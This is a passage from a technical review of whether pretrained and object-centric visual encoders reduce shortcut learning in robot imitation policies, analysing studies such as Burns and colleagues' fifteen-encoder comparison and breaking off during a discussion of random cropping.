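# Do Pretrained and Object-Centric Visual Encoders Reduce Shortcut Learning in Robots?

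## Shortcuts in imitation learning and what an encoder can change

In imitation learning, a person successfully steers a robot arm through a task several dozen times while a camera films the scene, and a neural network, called the policy, learns to reproduce the person's movements from the images. Nobody has to specify the task, but the recordings don't show what the person was paying attention to. If the task was to reach for a cup and the cup stood on a blue cloth in every recording, a policy that moves towards blue cloth fits the recordings as well as one that moves towards cups.

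The cloth-following policy has learned a shortcut, meaning it relies on a feature that predicts the right action in the training data but does not determine it. Here that spurious feature is the cloth, but a camera angle or a lamp can be one too. Much of the work on this problem focuses on the encoder, the network that turns a camera image into the numbers the policy takes as input. Some groups use an encoder already trained on a large collection of images or videos. Others crop the training images at random, or build encoders that split the scene into objects. The potential of these methods is easier to judge on a small example than on a real robot.

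### From image to action

In a hypothetical task, a table has two marked spots, left and right. In each demonstration, the cup stands on a blue cloth at one spot, the other spot is bare, and the operator reaches for the cup.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses supervised learning on these recordings to predict the operator's action from the image. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021), a study of imitation in video games, writes the loss for one recorded moment as −log π(a | f(s)), where s is the image, f is the encoder, π is the policy and a is the action the demonstrator took. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of that action. For continuous arm movements, a simple alternative is the squared distance between the predicted and recorded movements, and neither loss has a term that refers to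 cups.

The encoder can be trained together with the policy or frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the policy trains. A frozen encoder has usually been trained earlier on a large collection of images or videos, and its output is then called a pretrained visual representation. Because the policy has no other access to the image, it cannot recover anything a frozen encoder discards, but it can use anything the encoder keeps, including spurious features. Freezing is not obviously the better choice even for avoiding those features. The experiments in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* worked better when the encoder's weights were updated during imitation than when they stayed fixed.

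Encoders also differ in how they divide the scene into vectors. A global feature is one vector for the whole image, so the same few hundred numbers represent both the cup and the cloth. Dense features are one vector per image patch. An encoder that cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 16-pixel squares returns 196 vectors, a handful covering the cup and many more covering the cloth. Slot features are one vector per discovered object or region. One slot may hold the cup and another the cloth, but this split isn't guaranteed when the two always appear together. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026), a comparison of encoders for robot manipulation, obtains its K slots from dense features by slot attention, in which the slots compete to represent parts of the image. Its policy network treats visual input as a set of tokens, so the same architecture can read a global vector, a grid of patches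 or a set of slots.

### A definition that training data cannot check

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an observation x as the product of many factors, such as object position, background and viewpoint. The task-relevant factors u are those that causally influence the action y, and the task-irrelevant factors v are all the others. The right behaviour satisfies p(y | x) = p(y | u). A policy has learned a shortcut when π(y | x) ≠ π(y | u), meaning that its action changes with v even when u stays fixed. On the table with two spots, u is the side the cup is on and v is the side the cloth is on.

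This kind of shortcut can help a policy fit the training data only if u and v are dependent in that data, that is, p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) · p_train(v). Large robot datasets easily meet this condition because they combine small collections, each pairing a few tasks with a few scenes.

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the definition as the conditional mutual information I(a; v | u), which is how much information the action a gives about v when u is already known. For example, if separate coin flips decide whether the cup is on the left or right (u) and whether the cloth is on the left or right (v), a policy that reaches for the cloth scores 1 bit and a policy that reaches for the cup scores 0.

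The coin flips matter because the cloth is always under the cup in the original recordings. There, u determines v, so the quantity is zero for every policy, even one that ignores cups. Held-out recordings from the same sessions have the same problem. A low training loss or a high in-domain success rate (success in scenes that look like the demonstrations) therefore cannot rule out a shortcut, and testing for one requires moving the cloth.

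### Causal confusion

Before roboticists borrowed the word "shortcut" from image classification, imitation learning researchers already had a name for a closely related failure, "causal misidentification". In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) use the term for a policy that fails because it mistakes nuisance variables, which do not affect the expert's actions, for causes, which do. In their example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well but makes it drive badly. The same network drives well when the dashboard is masked out.

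De Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without information about the demonstrator's previous action. In the Atari games, they printed that action as a small number in the corner of the screen. Every policy reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the network given the number had lower held-out error but won less reward when it played. They also reprint results from another group's simulated driving study, in which adding the car's past positions improved the held-out score (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but the distance score fell from 269 to 145 and the collision score rose from 3.4 to 6.5. They read this as strong evidence of causal misidentification. The results are consistent with that reading, but nobody in that comparison altered the suspected cue and watched the car's response, so they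 are weaker evidence than the Pong experiment.

In the notation above, causes are u and nuisance variables are v, and the two definitions nearly coincide. They differ in where the correlation comes from. The previous action predicts the current one because actions persist over time, and this link weakens as soon as the policy's own actions replace the expert's, so deploying the policy is enough to expose the failure. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the symptom as low loss on recorded data and poor performance once the policy is in control. A blue cloth doesn't produce this symptom, because it stays where the experimenter put it, and a policy that relies on it can pass every trial in the laboratory where the recordings were made.

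Later papers use "causal confusion" both more narrowly and more broadly. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) narrows the subject to policies that repeat the previous action. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses human gaze to guide imitation, applies the term to any attention to irrelevant, non-causal factors. In this broader sense, the blue cloth example counts as causal confusion, and the term means about the same as shortcut learning.

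### Two kinds of test

An appearance-shift test changes how the scene looks, for example by turning off a lamp, changing the tabletop's texture or placing an unfamiliar object beside the cup. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) compares global, dense and slot features from frozen encoders in tests with distractors, lighting changes and new textures. A correlation-breaking test pairs a spurious feature from training with the wrong action cue. In the cup example, the blue cloth would be on the left and the cup on the right.

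Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, supply the mathematics behind this difference, working with image classifiers. Let p be the training distribution, q the test distribution and z a feature that does not cause the label. Where z takes values that occur in only one of the two, the data show diversity shift, which is half the summed difference |p(z) − q(z)| over those values. Where z takes values that occur in both but predicts the label differently, they show correlation shift:

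½ Σ_z √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y | p(y | z) − q(y | z) |

Diversity shift and correlation shift both run from 0 to 1. Suppose z is the colour and side of the cloth. If a red cloth replaces the blue one under the cup, training and test share no value of z, so diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0. If the blue cloth moves to the side without the cup, every value of z appeared in training but every prediction from it is wrong, so diversity shift is 0 and correlation shift is 1. Ye and colleagues ran algorithms designed for shifted data on benchmarks of each type and found that most beat plain training on at most one type. They studied classifiers and training algorithms rather than robots and encoders, but their result is a reason not to assume that a gain on one kind of test carries over to the other.

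When used to detect shortcuts, the appearance-shift test can give both false positives and false negatives. A policy that attends only to the cup has no shortcut, but it may still miss the cup if glare from a strong side lamp changes the cup's feature vector into something the policy never met in training. Another policy may follow only the cloth and still reach the right place, because the cloth remains recognisably blue under the lamp and is still under the cup. A better score under new lighting may therefore reflect steadier features of the cup, the cloth, or both.

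A test that breaks the correlation separates the two policies because the one that follows the cloth will go to the empty cloth. Xing and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a real robot. They filmed a banana only with the left camera and on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only with the right camera and without a tablecloth. They then asked the robot for each fruit in the other's setting. Human raters scored the videos 1 for a clear shortcut action, 0.5 for ambiguous behaviour and 0 for an attempt to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded. Because the score measures the direction of the error separately from task success, a clumsy grasp does not count as a shortcut.

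If all the training cups stood on cloth, a cup on bare wood also looks new, so some failures under this design will come from the unfamiliar appearance. The cleanest versions use only features that occurred in training and change only how they are paired.

### What an encoder could do about it

An encoder could discard v. If its output does not distinguish a cloth on the left from one on the right, no policy trained on that output can follow the cloth. But whether v is irrelevant depends on the task. A general-purpose encoder is trained before the task is chosen, and a cloth that is irrelevant when the robot picks up cups is essential when it folds laundry. Random cropping is more selective, since it makes the exact framing of the image a less reliable cue. But it shifts the cup and the cloth together, so it does not remove the correlation between them.

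An encoder could instead keep both u and v but make u easier to read. During training, a policy would then tend to learn to use the cup first, which would leave little error that using the cloth could reduce. Pretraining might have this effect if it yields features in which objects stand out from their surroundings, or the opposite effect if backgrounds dominate those features.

The remaining idea is to store u and v in separate vectors, as slots are meant to do, so that a cue can be deleted without removing other information. De Haan and colleagues train one policy under random masks over n disentangled factors, covering 2ⁿ guesses about which factors are causes. They then pick the right mask by querying the expert or by running the candidates and comparing rewards. Pfrommer and colleagues also mask factors in a disentangled representation, but choose which ones by changing the starting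 state of the system. Both methods need evidence from outside the recordings to decide what to delete.

### Availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's availability from its predictivity. Availability is how easily a network extracts the feature from its input, and predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Tong and colleagues use both concepts to explain robot shortcuts, which they say arise only when u and v are correlated in the recordings and v is more available than u.

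Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately in data generated from one core and one shortcut feature. They controlled predictivity through how often each feature's sign matched the label, and availability mainly through amplification, a factor that scales the feature up in the input. They measured bias as how much more a network relies on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would. When both features matched the label 90% of the time, networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature, and deeper networks did so more.

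In images, size had the same effect as amplification. When a ResNet-18, a common image network, classified pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, it relied more on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. A tablecloth could have the same advantage over a cup, because it covers far more pixels. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, making the background more predictive reduced accuracy on mismatched pictures much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy recovered when the experimenters removed patches of the background or its colour. The pattern also appeared in models pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which is evidence against the idea that pretraining alone makes a model favour objects over backgrounds. These are classification results, and a robot policy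 may behave differently.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) propose a mechanism for shortcut learning in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are independent directions in which the network can learn. The error along a direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so the network fits directions with large eigenvalues first. In the image datasets they examined, the shortcut aligned with these directions even though it predicted the labels less well than the true feature. In their analysis of linear networks, the shortcut still had more influence than the true feature after training converged, so training longer would not fix the problem.

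### A worked illustration

The following example is hypothetical. Let u = +1 when the cup is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, and let v give the cloth's position in the same way. The correct action is u. The encoder returns two numbers, a·u and b·v, where a and b are how strongly it encodes each object's position. The policy multiplies these numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results.

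In training u = v, so every pair of weights with a·w₁ + b·w₂ = 1 fits the demonstrations perfectly. Gradient descent from zero weights on the squared error finds the pair with the smallest norm, w₁ = a/(a² + b²) and w₂ = b/(a² + b²). The policy's prediction is then

(a²u + b²v) / (a² + b²)

With a = 1 and b = 3 it puts 90% of its weight on the cloth. With a = 3 and b = 1 it puts 10% there. For a cup on the left, where +1 is the correct output, the two encoders give these results:

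| Scene | a = 1, b = 3 | a = 3, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth under the cup (v = +1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No cloth (v = 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cloth on the other side (v = −1) | −0.8 | 0.8 |

If the arm only goes left or right, only the sign matters. The cloth-heavy policy then passes the test without a cloth and fails only when the cloth lies on the wrong side. The cup and the cloth already have separate coordinates here, but this did not prevent the 90% reliance on the cloth. Setting b = 0 discards the cloth and so removes that reliance entirely.

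Unfreezing the encoder does not help in this toy case. If the policy weights start at zero and gradient descent with very small steps also adjusts a and b, each scale grows in step with its own weight. The contributions a·w₁ and b·w₂ stay in the ratio a² : b², calculated from the starting values of a and b, so the split remains 90 to 10.

Adding a single noiseless demonstration with the cup on the left and the cloth on the right removes the policy's reliance on the cloth. The weights must then also satisfy a·w₁ − b·w₂ = 1, which leaves only w₁ = 1/a and w₂ = 0. This holds for any a above zero, however faint the cup is in the encoder's output. The data determine whether both cues fit equally well, and when they do, the encoder's scales determine which one the policy prefers.

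Suppose one demonstration in ten has the cloth on the wrong side, and the training loss adds the sum of the squared policy weights to the mean squared error, a common way to discourage large weights. With a = 1 and b = 3, the fitted prediction is about 0.30u + 0.51v, which sends the arm to the cloth when the cup and cloth are on opposite sides. With a = 3 and b = 1, it is about 0.86u + 0.06v, which sends the arm to the cup. The encoder matters again because a faint cup needs a large weight, which the penalty discourages, even though the demonstrations contain enough information to identify the cup as the target.

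The expression for the prediction also appears in the theory of Hermann and colleagues. For a linear network, they derive a single learnable direction, which reduces to (a²u + b²v)/(a² + b²) when two features are equally predictive. They also prove that linear networks are unbiased with respect to availability. This is consistent with the expression because they measure bias by how much the normalised prediction changes when one feature is rescaled. With only one direction to learn, rescaling multiplies the whole prediction by a constant and normalising cancels it, so the measure is zero whatever the split between u and v. Their simulations find linear models close to the optimum, but the two features often disagree in those simulations, so the data can largely determine the weights.

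Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that even a linear model can rely on a shortcut that some of its training samples contradict. They gave the model one feature that always equalled the label and 298 dimensions of noise. They also gave it a shortcut feature that was ten times larger than the first but agreed with the label only 90% of the time. After training on 1,000 samples with cross-entropy, the loss −log π used above for discrete actions, the model classified every training sample correctly. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40%, worse than guessing. The model had used the shortcut to classify most of the training samples and the noise to memorise the exceptions.

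Their explanation is that cross-entropy favours the solution with the widest margin for a given weight size, where a margin is how far a sample sits on the correct side of the decision boundary. For the same weight size, relying on a large shortcut plus some noise gives a wider margin than relying on the small reliable feature. They also prove that if every sample must have the same margin, and there are more samples than dimensions, only the reliable feature keeps any weight. An exact least-squares fit to noiseless actions of ±1 meets that condition, which is why one contrary demonstration was enough on the two-spot table. A policy that chooses among discrete actions under cross-entropy has no such guarantee, and a camera image has far more than 298 irrelevant dimensions that the policy could use to memorise the few cups that stood off the cloth.

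## Fifteen frozen encoders tested under new lighting, textures and objects

Roboticists first adopted pretrained encoders mainly to reduce the number of demonstrations they needed, not to prevent shortcut learning. In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) froze off-the-shelf image encoders and trained policies on their output by behaviour cloning. They worked in four simulated domains: indoor navigation, a set of simple walking and reaching bodies, a dexterous hand, and a robot arm in a kitchen. Outside the navigation domain, they had only 25 to 100 demonstrations per task. Every pretrained encoder, though trained on ordinary photo collections, beat an encoder trained from scratch along with the policy. The best version, which combined features from three layers of one network, roughly matched policies that read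 exact positions from the simulator.

Parisi and colleagues tested each policy in the same simulator that supplied its demonstrations. In the kitchen, the scene stayed the same between episodes while the arm's starting pose changed. The success rates are therefore in-domain and cannot rule out a shortcut.

Parisi and colleagues made one comparison that is relevant to changes in appearance. It used MoCo, a method for training an encoder on unlabelled photographs. MoCo alters each photograph twice and trains the encoder to produce similar features for the two copies and different features for different photographs. If the alterations change colour, the encoder learns to ignore colour and lighting. They trained one version with colour changes only and another with crops only. The colour version did worse in three of the four domains, and the crop version did best on average. But the test scenes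 had the same colours as the demonstrations, so a policy had little to gain from features that ignore colour. Under new lighting, the colour version could do better than the crop version.

### How R3M, MVP and VIP learn

Three encoders from 2022 are based on the idea that an encoder for manipulation should learn from images of people handling things. The first, *R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022), is a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, trained on Ego4D. Ego4D contains more than 3,500 hours of first-person video with written descriptions of what the person is doing.

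Part of the R3M loss compares frames by time. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the features of three frames in the order they were filmed, z′ the feature of a frame from another video, and S the negative distance between two features. The encoder minimises

−log [ exp S(z₁, z₂) / ( exp S(z₁, z₂) + exp S(z₁, z₃) + exp S(z₁, z′) ) ]

which places frames that are close in time close together. A second term trains a small network to judge, from the features alone, whether the change between two frames matches the written description. A penalty on the size of the features keeps the vector sparse.

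Nair and colleagues wanted the features to omit what is irrelevant to manipulation, such as backgrounds. Their loss only partly encourages this. A frame from another video usually has a different background, so the term with z′ rewards the encoder for recording backgrounds, and the size penalty applies equally to all features. In their own tests, with the encoder frozen, R3M raised success across 12 simulated tasks by over 20% compared with training from scratch, and by over 10% compared with MoCo and with CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. A real arm in a cluttered apartment also learned tasks such as folding a towel from 20 demonstrations, with an average success rate above 50%.

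MVP (Masked Visual Pretraining) uses masked autoencoding, which hides three quarters of an image's patches, passes the rest through the encoder, and trains a second network to reconstruct the image from the encoder's output. The loss is the squared pixel error, so a wall that fills half the image contributes far more to it than a cup does. MVP's training images come from Ego4D, three other video collections of people using their hands, and ImageNet. VIP (Value-Implicit Pre-Training) trains a ResNet-50 on Ego4D with a reinforcement learning objective, rewritten so that it needs no record of actions. It is meant to produce features that help a robot plan, or learn by trial and error, on tasks that the videos don't contain.

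### The test

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 encoders on ten simulated tasks, changing the scenes after training. Five tasks are in FrankaKitchen, where an arm opens a microwave, slides or pulls open a cabinet, turns a knob or switches on a light. The other five are Meta-World tabletop tasks, such as hammering a nail or fitting a ring onto a peg.

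Each policy was a two-layer network that took the frozen encoder's output and the arm's joint readings as input. It learned its task from ten demonstrations by minimising the squared error in the action. Each encoder had 60 policies, covering ten tasks, two camera angles and three random seeds. Burns and colleagues evaluated each policy once in the training scene and ten times under changed conditions, with no further training. The changes were new lighting, new textures, and one, three or nine distractors from a standard set of household objects. Across all fifteen encoders, this made 9,000 evaluations under changed conditions, and each encoder's average covers 6,000 runs. Those runs share 60 policies and ten tasks, so they carry much less information than 6,000 independent trials would.

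All of these are appearance-shift tests. The demonstrations use the simulators' standard lighting and textures, which stay constant and so cannot be correlated with the action. A policy that fails under new lighting has therefore not learned to use the lighting to choose its actions. A policy could still learn other shortcuts that none of the ten changes would expose. For example, FrankaKitchen moves the whole kitchen at the start of each episode, so the microwave keeps its place relative to the cabinets, and a policy could find the microwave door by looking at a cabinet. Detecting that shortcut would require moving the microwave without moving the cabinets.

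### Manipulation encoders fall behind

In the training scenes, R3M and VIP comfortably beat the standard encoders, though R3M had an advantage because Burns and colleagues reused its tasks, demonstrations and training procedure. Under shift, the best encoder designed for manipulation ranked seventh of the 15, and R3M and MVP both did worse than a plain vision transformer trained to label ImageNet photographs. (A vision transformer, or ViT, is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.) The success rate of a small early version of MVP fell from 39.86% in the training scenes to 6.63% under shift. In a later benchmark that includes slot-based encoders, R3M scored zero under shift.

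DINO trains a network without labels to give matching outputs for differently altered copies of the same photograph. The DINO vision transformer beat R3M, MVP and VIP on every kind of shift except distractors in Meta-World. Burns and colleagues attribute that exception to averaging the distractor score over scenes with one, three and nine added objects, which favours encoders that start from a high score in the training scene. Success fell less for several vision transformers trained without labels than for R3M and VIP as objects were added.

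More data, or data closer to the task, does not account for the ranking. R3M and VIP were trained on about 4.3 million frames from Ego4D, compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million images. DINOv2, a compressed version of a model trained on 142 million images, did worse than the original DINO in the training scenes and under shift. Architecture explains some of the ranking, since six of the seven best encoders under shift were vision transformers. When Burns and colleagues compared a transformer with a ResNet trained the same way, the transformer was much stronger when both were trained with DINO or with ordinary ImageNet labels, and about equal when both were trained with MoCo-v3, a later version of MoCo.

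The alterations used in pretraining are another candidate. Here are the ten vision transformers in the comparison:

| Encoder | What it learned to do | Training images | Random colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Match altered copies of a photo | 1.2 million | Yes |
| MoCo-v3, small and base (two encoders) | Match altered copies, separate different photos | 1.2 million | Yes |
| DINOv2 | As DINO | 142 million | Yes |
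| Supervised | Name the object | 1.2 million | No |
| Supervised, stylised | Name the object in repainted photos | 1.2 million | No |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 400 million pairs | No |
| Masked autoencoder | Redraw hidden patches | 1.2 million | No |
| MVP, base | Redraw hidden patches | 4.5 million | No |
| MVP, small | Redraw hidden patches | 0.7 million | No |

DINO and MoCo-v3 learn from copies of images with altered colours. New lighting and textures change an image in a similar way, so these encoders' features should change less under the shifts in this test. The stylised encoder learns something similar from photographs whose textures no longer match their objects, and it also did well. Burns and colleagues conclude that the choice of alterations matters more than whether the training used labels. The results fit that conclusion, but DINO and the masked autoencoder also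 differ in their loss, and the comparison didn't include any method trained both with and without colour changes. DINOv2 also doesn't fit the pattern neatly.

Burns and colleagues also say that their results contradict Parisi and colleagues, who found that training without labels gives better features for control. The conflict is narrower than this suggests, because Parisi and colleagues' evidence came from MoCo, and a MoCo encoder was also strong in the later test. The label-free method that did worse than supervised training was masked autoencoding.

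### The segmentation score

Burns and colleagues then looked for a property of the encoder that would let them predict success under shift without training any policies. They settled on how well a vision transformer's attention picks out objects, which the network was not trained to do.

1. The transformer cuts a photograph into patches and adds one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information about the whole image.
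2. In the last attention layer, each of several attention heads gives every patch a weight, which sets how much that patch contributes to the class token.
3. Averaging the weights over the heads and stretching the result back to the size of the photograph gives a map of where the class token attends.
4. A fixed rule turns the map into a mask that marks each pixel as object or not.
5. The Jaccard index compares the mask A with an outline B drawn by people. It is the area the two share divided by the area that either covers, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

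The final score is the index averaged over PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with outlined objects. Suppose an object covers 40 of 196 patches and the mask marks 50, 30 of them on the object. The object and mask together cover 60 patches, so the index is 30/60, or 0.5. A mask over the whole picture would score 40/196, or about 0.2.

Across the vision transformers, this score had a strong positive correlation with average success under shift, in both linear fit (R²) and rank order (Spearman's ρ). Burns and colleagues compared it with three better-known predictors.

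Success in the training scenes was also positively related to success under shift, with large exceptions such as the small MVP model. ImageNet accuracy, measured with a linear classifier on the frozen features, was a poor predictor of success under shift for vision transformers. By contrast, *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods* (2023), which benchmarked 14 pretrained vision models, found that a similar measure, nearest-neighbour classification accuracy, did help predict control performance. It also found that an encoder's effectiveness depends heavily on how the policy learns, so rankings from a single policy design, such as those from Burns and colleagues' simulations, may not carry over to other designs.

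Shape bias is measured on pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. It is the share of decisions that follow shape, among those that follow either cue. These pictures are the image-classification counterpart of a correlation-breaking test, since two cues that normally go together point to different answers. For vision transformers, shape bias had little relation to how well policies coped with new lighting or textures, in line with Ye and colleagues' findings on image classifiers.

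Burns and colleagues tested whether a high segmentation score is a handicap in crowded scenes, since attention that picks out objects will also pick out distractors. The encoders with the highest scores kept the highest success as distractors were added, while in one of their illustrations MVP's attention moved to a box of sugar.

The score may also be relevant to shortcuts. In the earlier example with the cup and the cloth, the policy's reliance on each depended on how strongly the encoder represented it. Attention that concentrates on objects should make them stronger relative to walls and tabletops in the vector the policy reads. That would help against a shortcut based on the background, but not against one based on a second object, because a mask can raise the score by covering any labelled object, whether or not the task involves it. The score also measures where the class token attends,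 and a policy that reads the patches directly may use quite different information.

### Ten points on a graph

The correlation for the segmentation score uses ten encoders, but the correlations for ImageNet accuracy and shape bias use seven, because the rest had no ready-made classifiers. A rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 with ten encoders, or about 0.79 with seven, to be significant at the usual 5% level. A real but moderate link between ImageNet accuracy and robustness could easily have gone unnoticed. The encouraging result for shape bias among ResNets comes from three encoders.

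The three missing encoders, all vision transformers without a classifier, are masked autoencoders, and two of them are versions of MVP. If masked autoencoders have both poor segmentation and poor success under shift, as MVP does, they could produce much of the correlation between the two by themselves. The rival predictors were tested without these encoders, so a fair comparison would compute all the correlations on the same seven encoders.

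Even a count of ten overstates the variety, because the points cluster by training method. Two encoders use MoCo-v3, two use some form of DINO and three use masked autoencoding. These methods differ in several ways at once, including their use of colour changes during training. Segmentation may make a policy robust, but the data also fit the idea that certain training methods produce both good segmentation and features that stay steady under new colours. An experiment could separate these explanations by using encoders from a single method and varying how well their attention segments.

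### Picking up a screwdriver

Burns and colleagues also tested two encoders, MVP and MoCo-v3, on ALOHA, a real two-armed robot. They collected 50 demonstrations with four cameras and trained one policy with each encoder, using transformers of the same size. The MoCo-v3 policy picked up a screwdriver in four of ten trials and the MVP policy in none. The MVP policy failed to locate the screwdriver, while the MoCo-v3 policy found it reliably and more often made mistakes in choosing where to grip.

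Four successes in ten trials against none in ten gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09 on Fisher's exact test, so the difference could be due to chance. The light came from a different direction in the test scene, but the screwdriver had also moved, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of lighting. Burns and colleagues report no success rate for the original lighting and positions, so the MVP policy may have been poor there too. The encoder also started from pretrained weights but was then trained with the policy, so this experiment didn't test frozen features.

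The abstract says that the segmentation score "predicts real-world performance" on this robot. But the comparison shows only that the encoder with the higher score did better, because it covers just two encoders, which also differ in training images, loss and colour changes. An additional experiment in the simulated kitchen supports the broader ranking. It used 25 demonstrations and trained the encoders along with the policy, and the standard encoders still did better under shift than those designed for manipulation.

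### Which pictures to pretrain on

MVP and DINO differ in both method and data, so comparing them can't show whether videos of hands are a poor source of training images. In *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, Dasari, Srirama and colleagues (2023) held the method fixed. They trained masked autoencoders on one million images from each of five sources: ImageNet, Ego4D, the online video collections Kinetics and 100 Days of Hands, and RoboNet, which contains images of robots pushing objects. They then trained each encoder further on 50 demonstrations per task.

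The real-arm tasks were stacking a block, pouring almonds from a cup, and putting an object in a toaster. The pouring and toasting tests used objects absent from the demonstrations. Average success was 44% with an encoder pretrained on Kinetics, 41% with ImageNet, 38% with 100 Days of Hands, 30% with RoboNet and 28% with Ego4D. It was 25% with ready-made MVP weights, which were trained on more than twice as many images, and 0% without pretraining.

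Dasari and colleagues conclude that the variety of the images matters more than their number or their similarity to the robot's task. ImageNet covers a thousand kinds of object, whereas neighbouring frames of an Ego4D video look much alike. A mixture of all five sources scored 41% with either one or two million images. Adding a million images from 100 Days of Hands to the smaller mixture raised the score to 60%. The individual gaps are not large for the number of trials; ImageNet leads Ego4D by 13 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10.

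This supports Burns and colleagues' doubts about first-person video, on real hardware and with new objects, but it also weakens their main evidence, which comes from simulation. Ego4D did best of the five sources in simulation, at 74%. Across all the models Dasari and colleagues trained, simulated success explained only 32% of the variance in real success. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57, so they overstate the gap when they call the two kinds of result almost entirely uncorrelated. But Dasari and colleagues' simulated tasks included Meta-World and the same Franka kitchen that Burns and colleagues used, so the 15 encoders could rank quite differently on a robot than in these simulators.

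### Whether a good encoder records the lighting

Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* that the best encoder for control is the one that captures the whole state of the scene, whereas Nair and colleagues wanted an encoder that leaves out the background. The scene's state includes each object's position, orientation, size and material, the robot's joint angles and gripper position, and the type of lighting, all of which a simulator can supply exactly.

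They trained single linear layers to predict these quantities from the features of each of nine pretrained encoders. They rescaled each accuracy so that the worst encoder scored 0 and the best 1, then averaged the results into one score per encoder. Separately, they trained policies, mostly on the frozen encoders, with 50 demonstrations per task. The table gives the correlation (Pearson's r) between several scores and the policies' success. SimplerEnv imitates real laboratory scenes and has separate tasks for a Google robot and a WidowX arm.

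| Simulator | Full state | Segmentation | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.691 | −0.268 | 0.587 | −0.905 |
| RoboCasa | 0.760 | 0.527 | 0.242 | −0.291 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.871 | −0.475 | −0.660 | 0.633 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 0.688 | 0.048 | −0.250 | 0.286 |
| Average | 0.753 | −0.042 | −0.020 | −0.069 |

The segmentation score predicts poorly here, but this test differs from Burns and colleagues' in two important ways. The nine encoders include ResNets and an image generator as well as vision transformers, and three of the four sets of tasks were not chosen for a change in appearance. Dong and colleagues single out RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens, for its large difference between training and test scenes. The segmentation score predicts better there than on the other three sets, but still less well than the full-state score.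 With nine encoders, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, and the full-state score's does in every row. The correlation for shape bias ranges from −0.905 to 0.633 across simulators, so a strong correlation in a single simulator is weak evidence.

This doesn't show that recording the lighting helps. Dong and colleagues also ranked the encoders by each part of the state alone. To score a ranking, they found the largest difference in success between each encoder and any other it was placed in the wrong order with, then averaged these differences, so lower is better. In Meta-World, lighting alone scored 0.073 and material 0.153, against 0.037 for the full state and 0.032 for object size. Rankings by lighting or material predicted success less well than rankings by the full state in all four sets of tasks. For the WidowX tasks, object orientation alone scored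 0.032, better than the full state's 0.069. The position and shape of objects seem to account for much of the predictive power, and they are mostly what a policy needs.

Dong and colleagues also trained five encoders to predict the state while learning the Meta-World tasks. Success rose by 2.8 to 7.2 percentage points. Training the encoders to keep lighting and material in their features evidently did not reduce overall success on those tasks, but the experiment did not include a change of lighting or a misleading cue.

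The two ideas conflict less than they seem to, because a linear readout and a policy respond differently to the strength of a feature. In the cup-and-cloth example, the policy's reliance on the cloth was 10% with one encoder and 90% with the other. A linear layer trained to predict the cloth's side would be exactly right with both, because it can scale up a faint feature. Dong and colleagues' score would therefore be the same for both encoders. An encoder can record the whole scene and still give some protection against the shortcut by making the cup much easier to use than the cloth.

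The state score depends somewhat on feature strength, because real features are noisy and weak ones are harder to decode. However, it does not measure how strong the relevant features are compared with the others. A policy with information about the lighting might even learn to correct for it, but only from demonstrations filmed under more than one lighting condition.

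## Random cropping and encoders trained with the policy

Random cropping varies the training images without new filming. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) found it crucial for policies that work from camera images. It also complicates the case for pretrained encoders, because some studies cropped the images for one encoder but not for the others being compared.

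### What a crop moves

A random crop cuts a slightly smaller window from each training image, at a new position each time. *CURL* (2020), a reinforcement learning method, cuts windows of 84 by 84 pixels from images of 100 by 100. When the policy reads several frames at once, the window is in the same position in every frame. At test time, the window is always central.

Random shift is a version for images that already have the right size. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) describes two steps:

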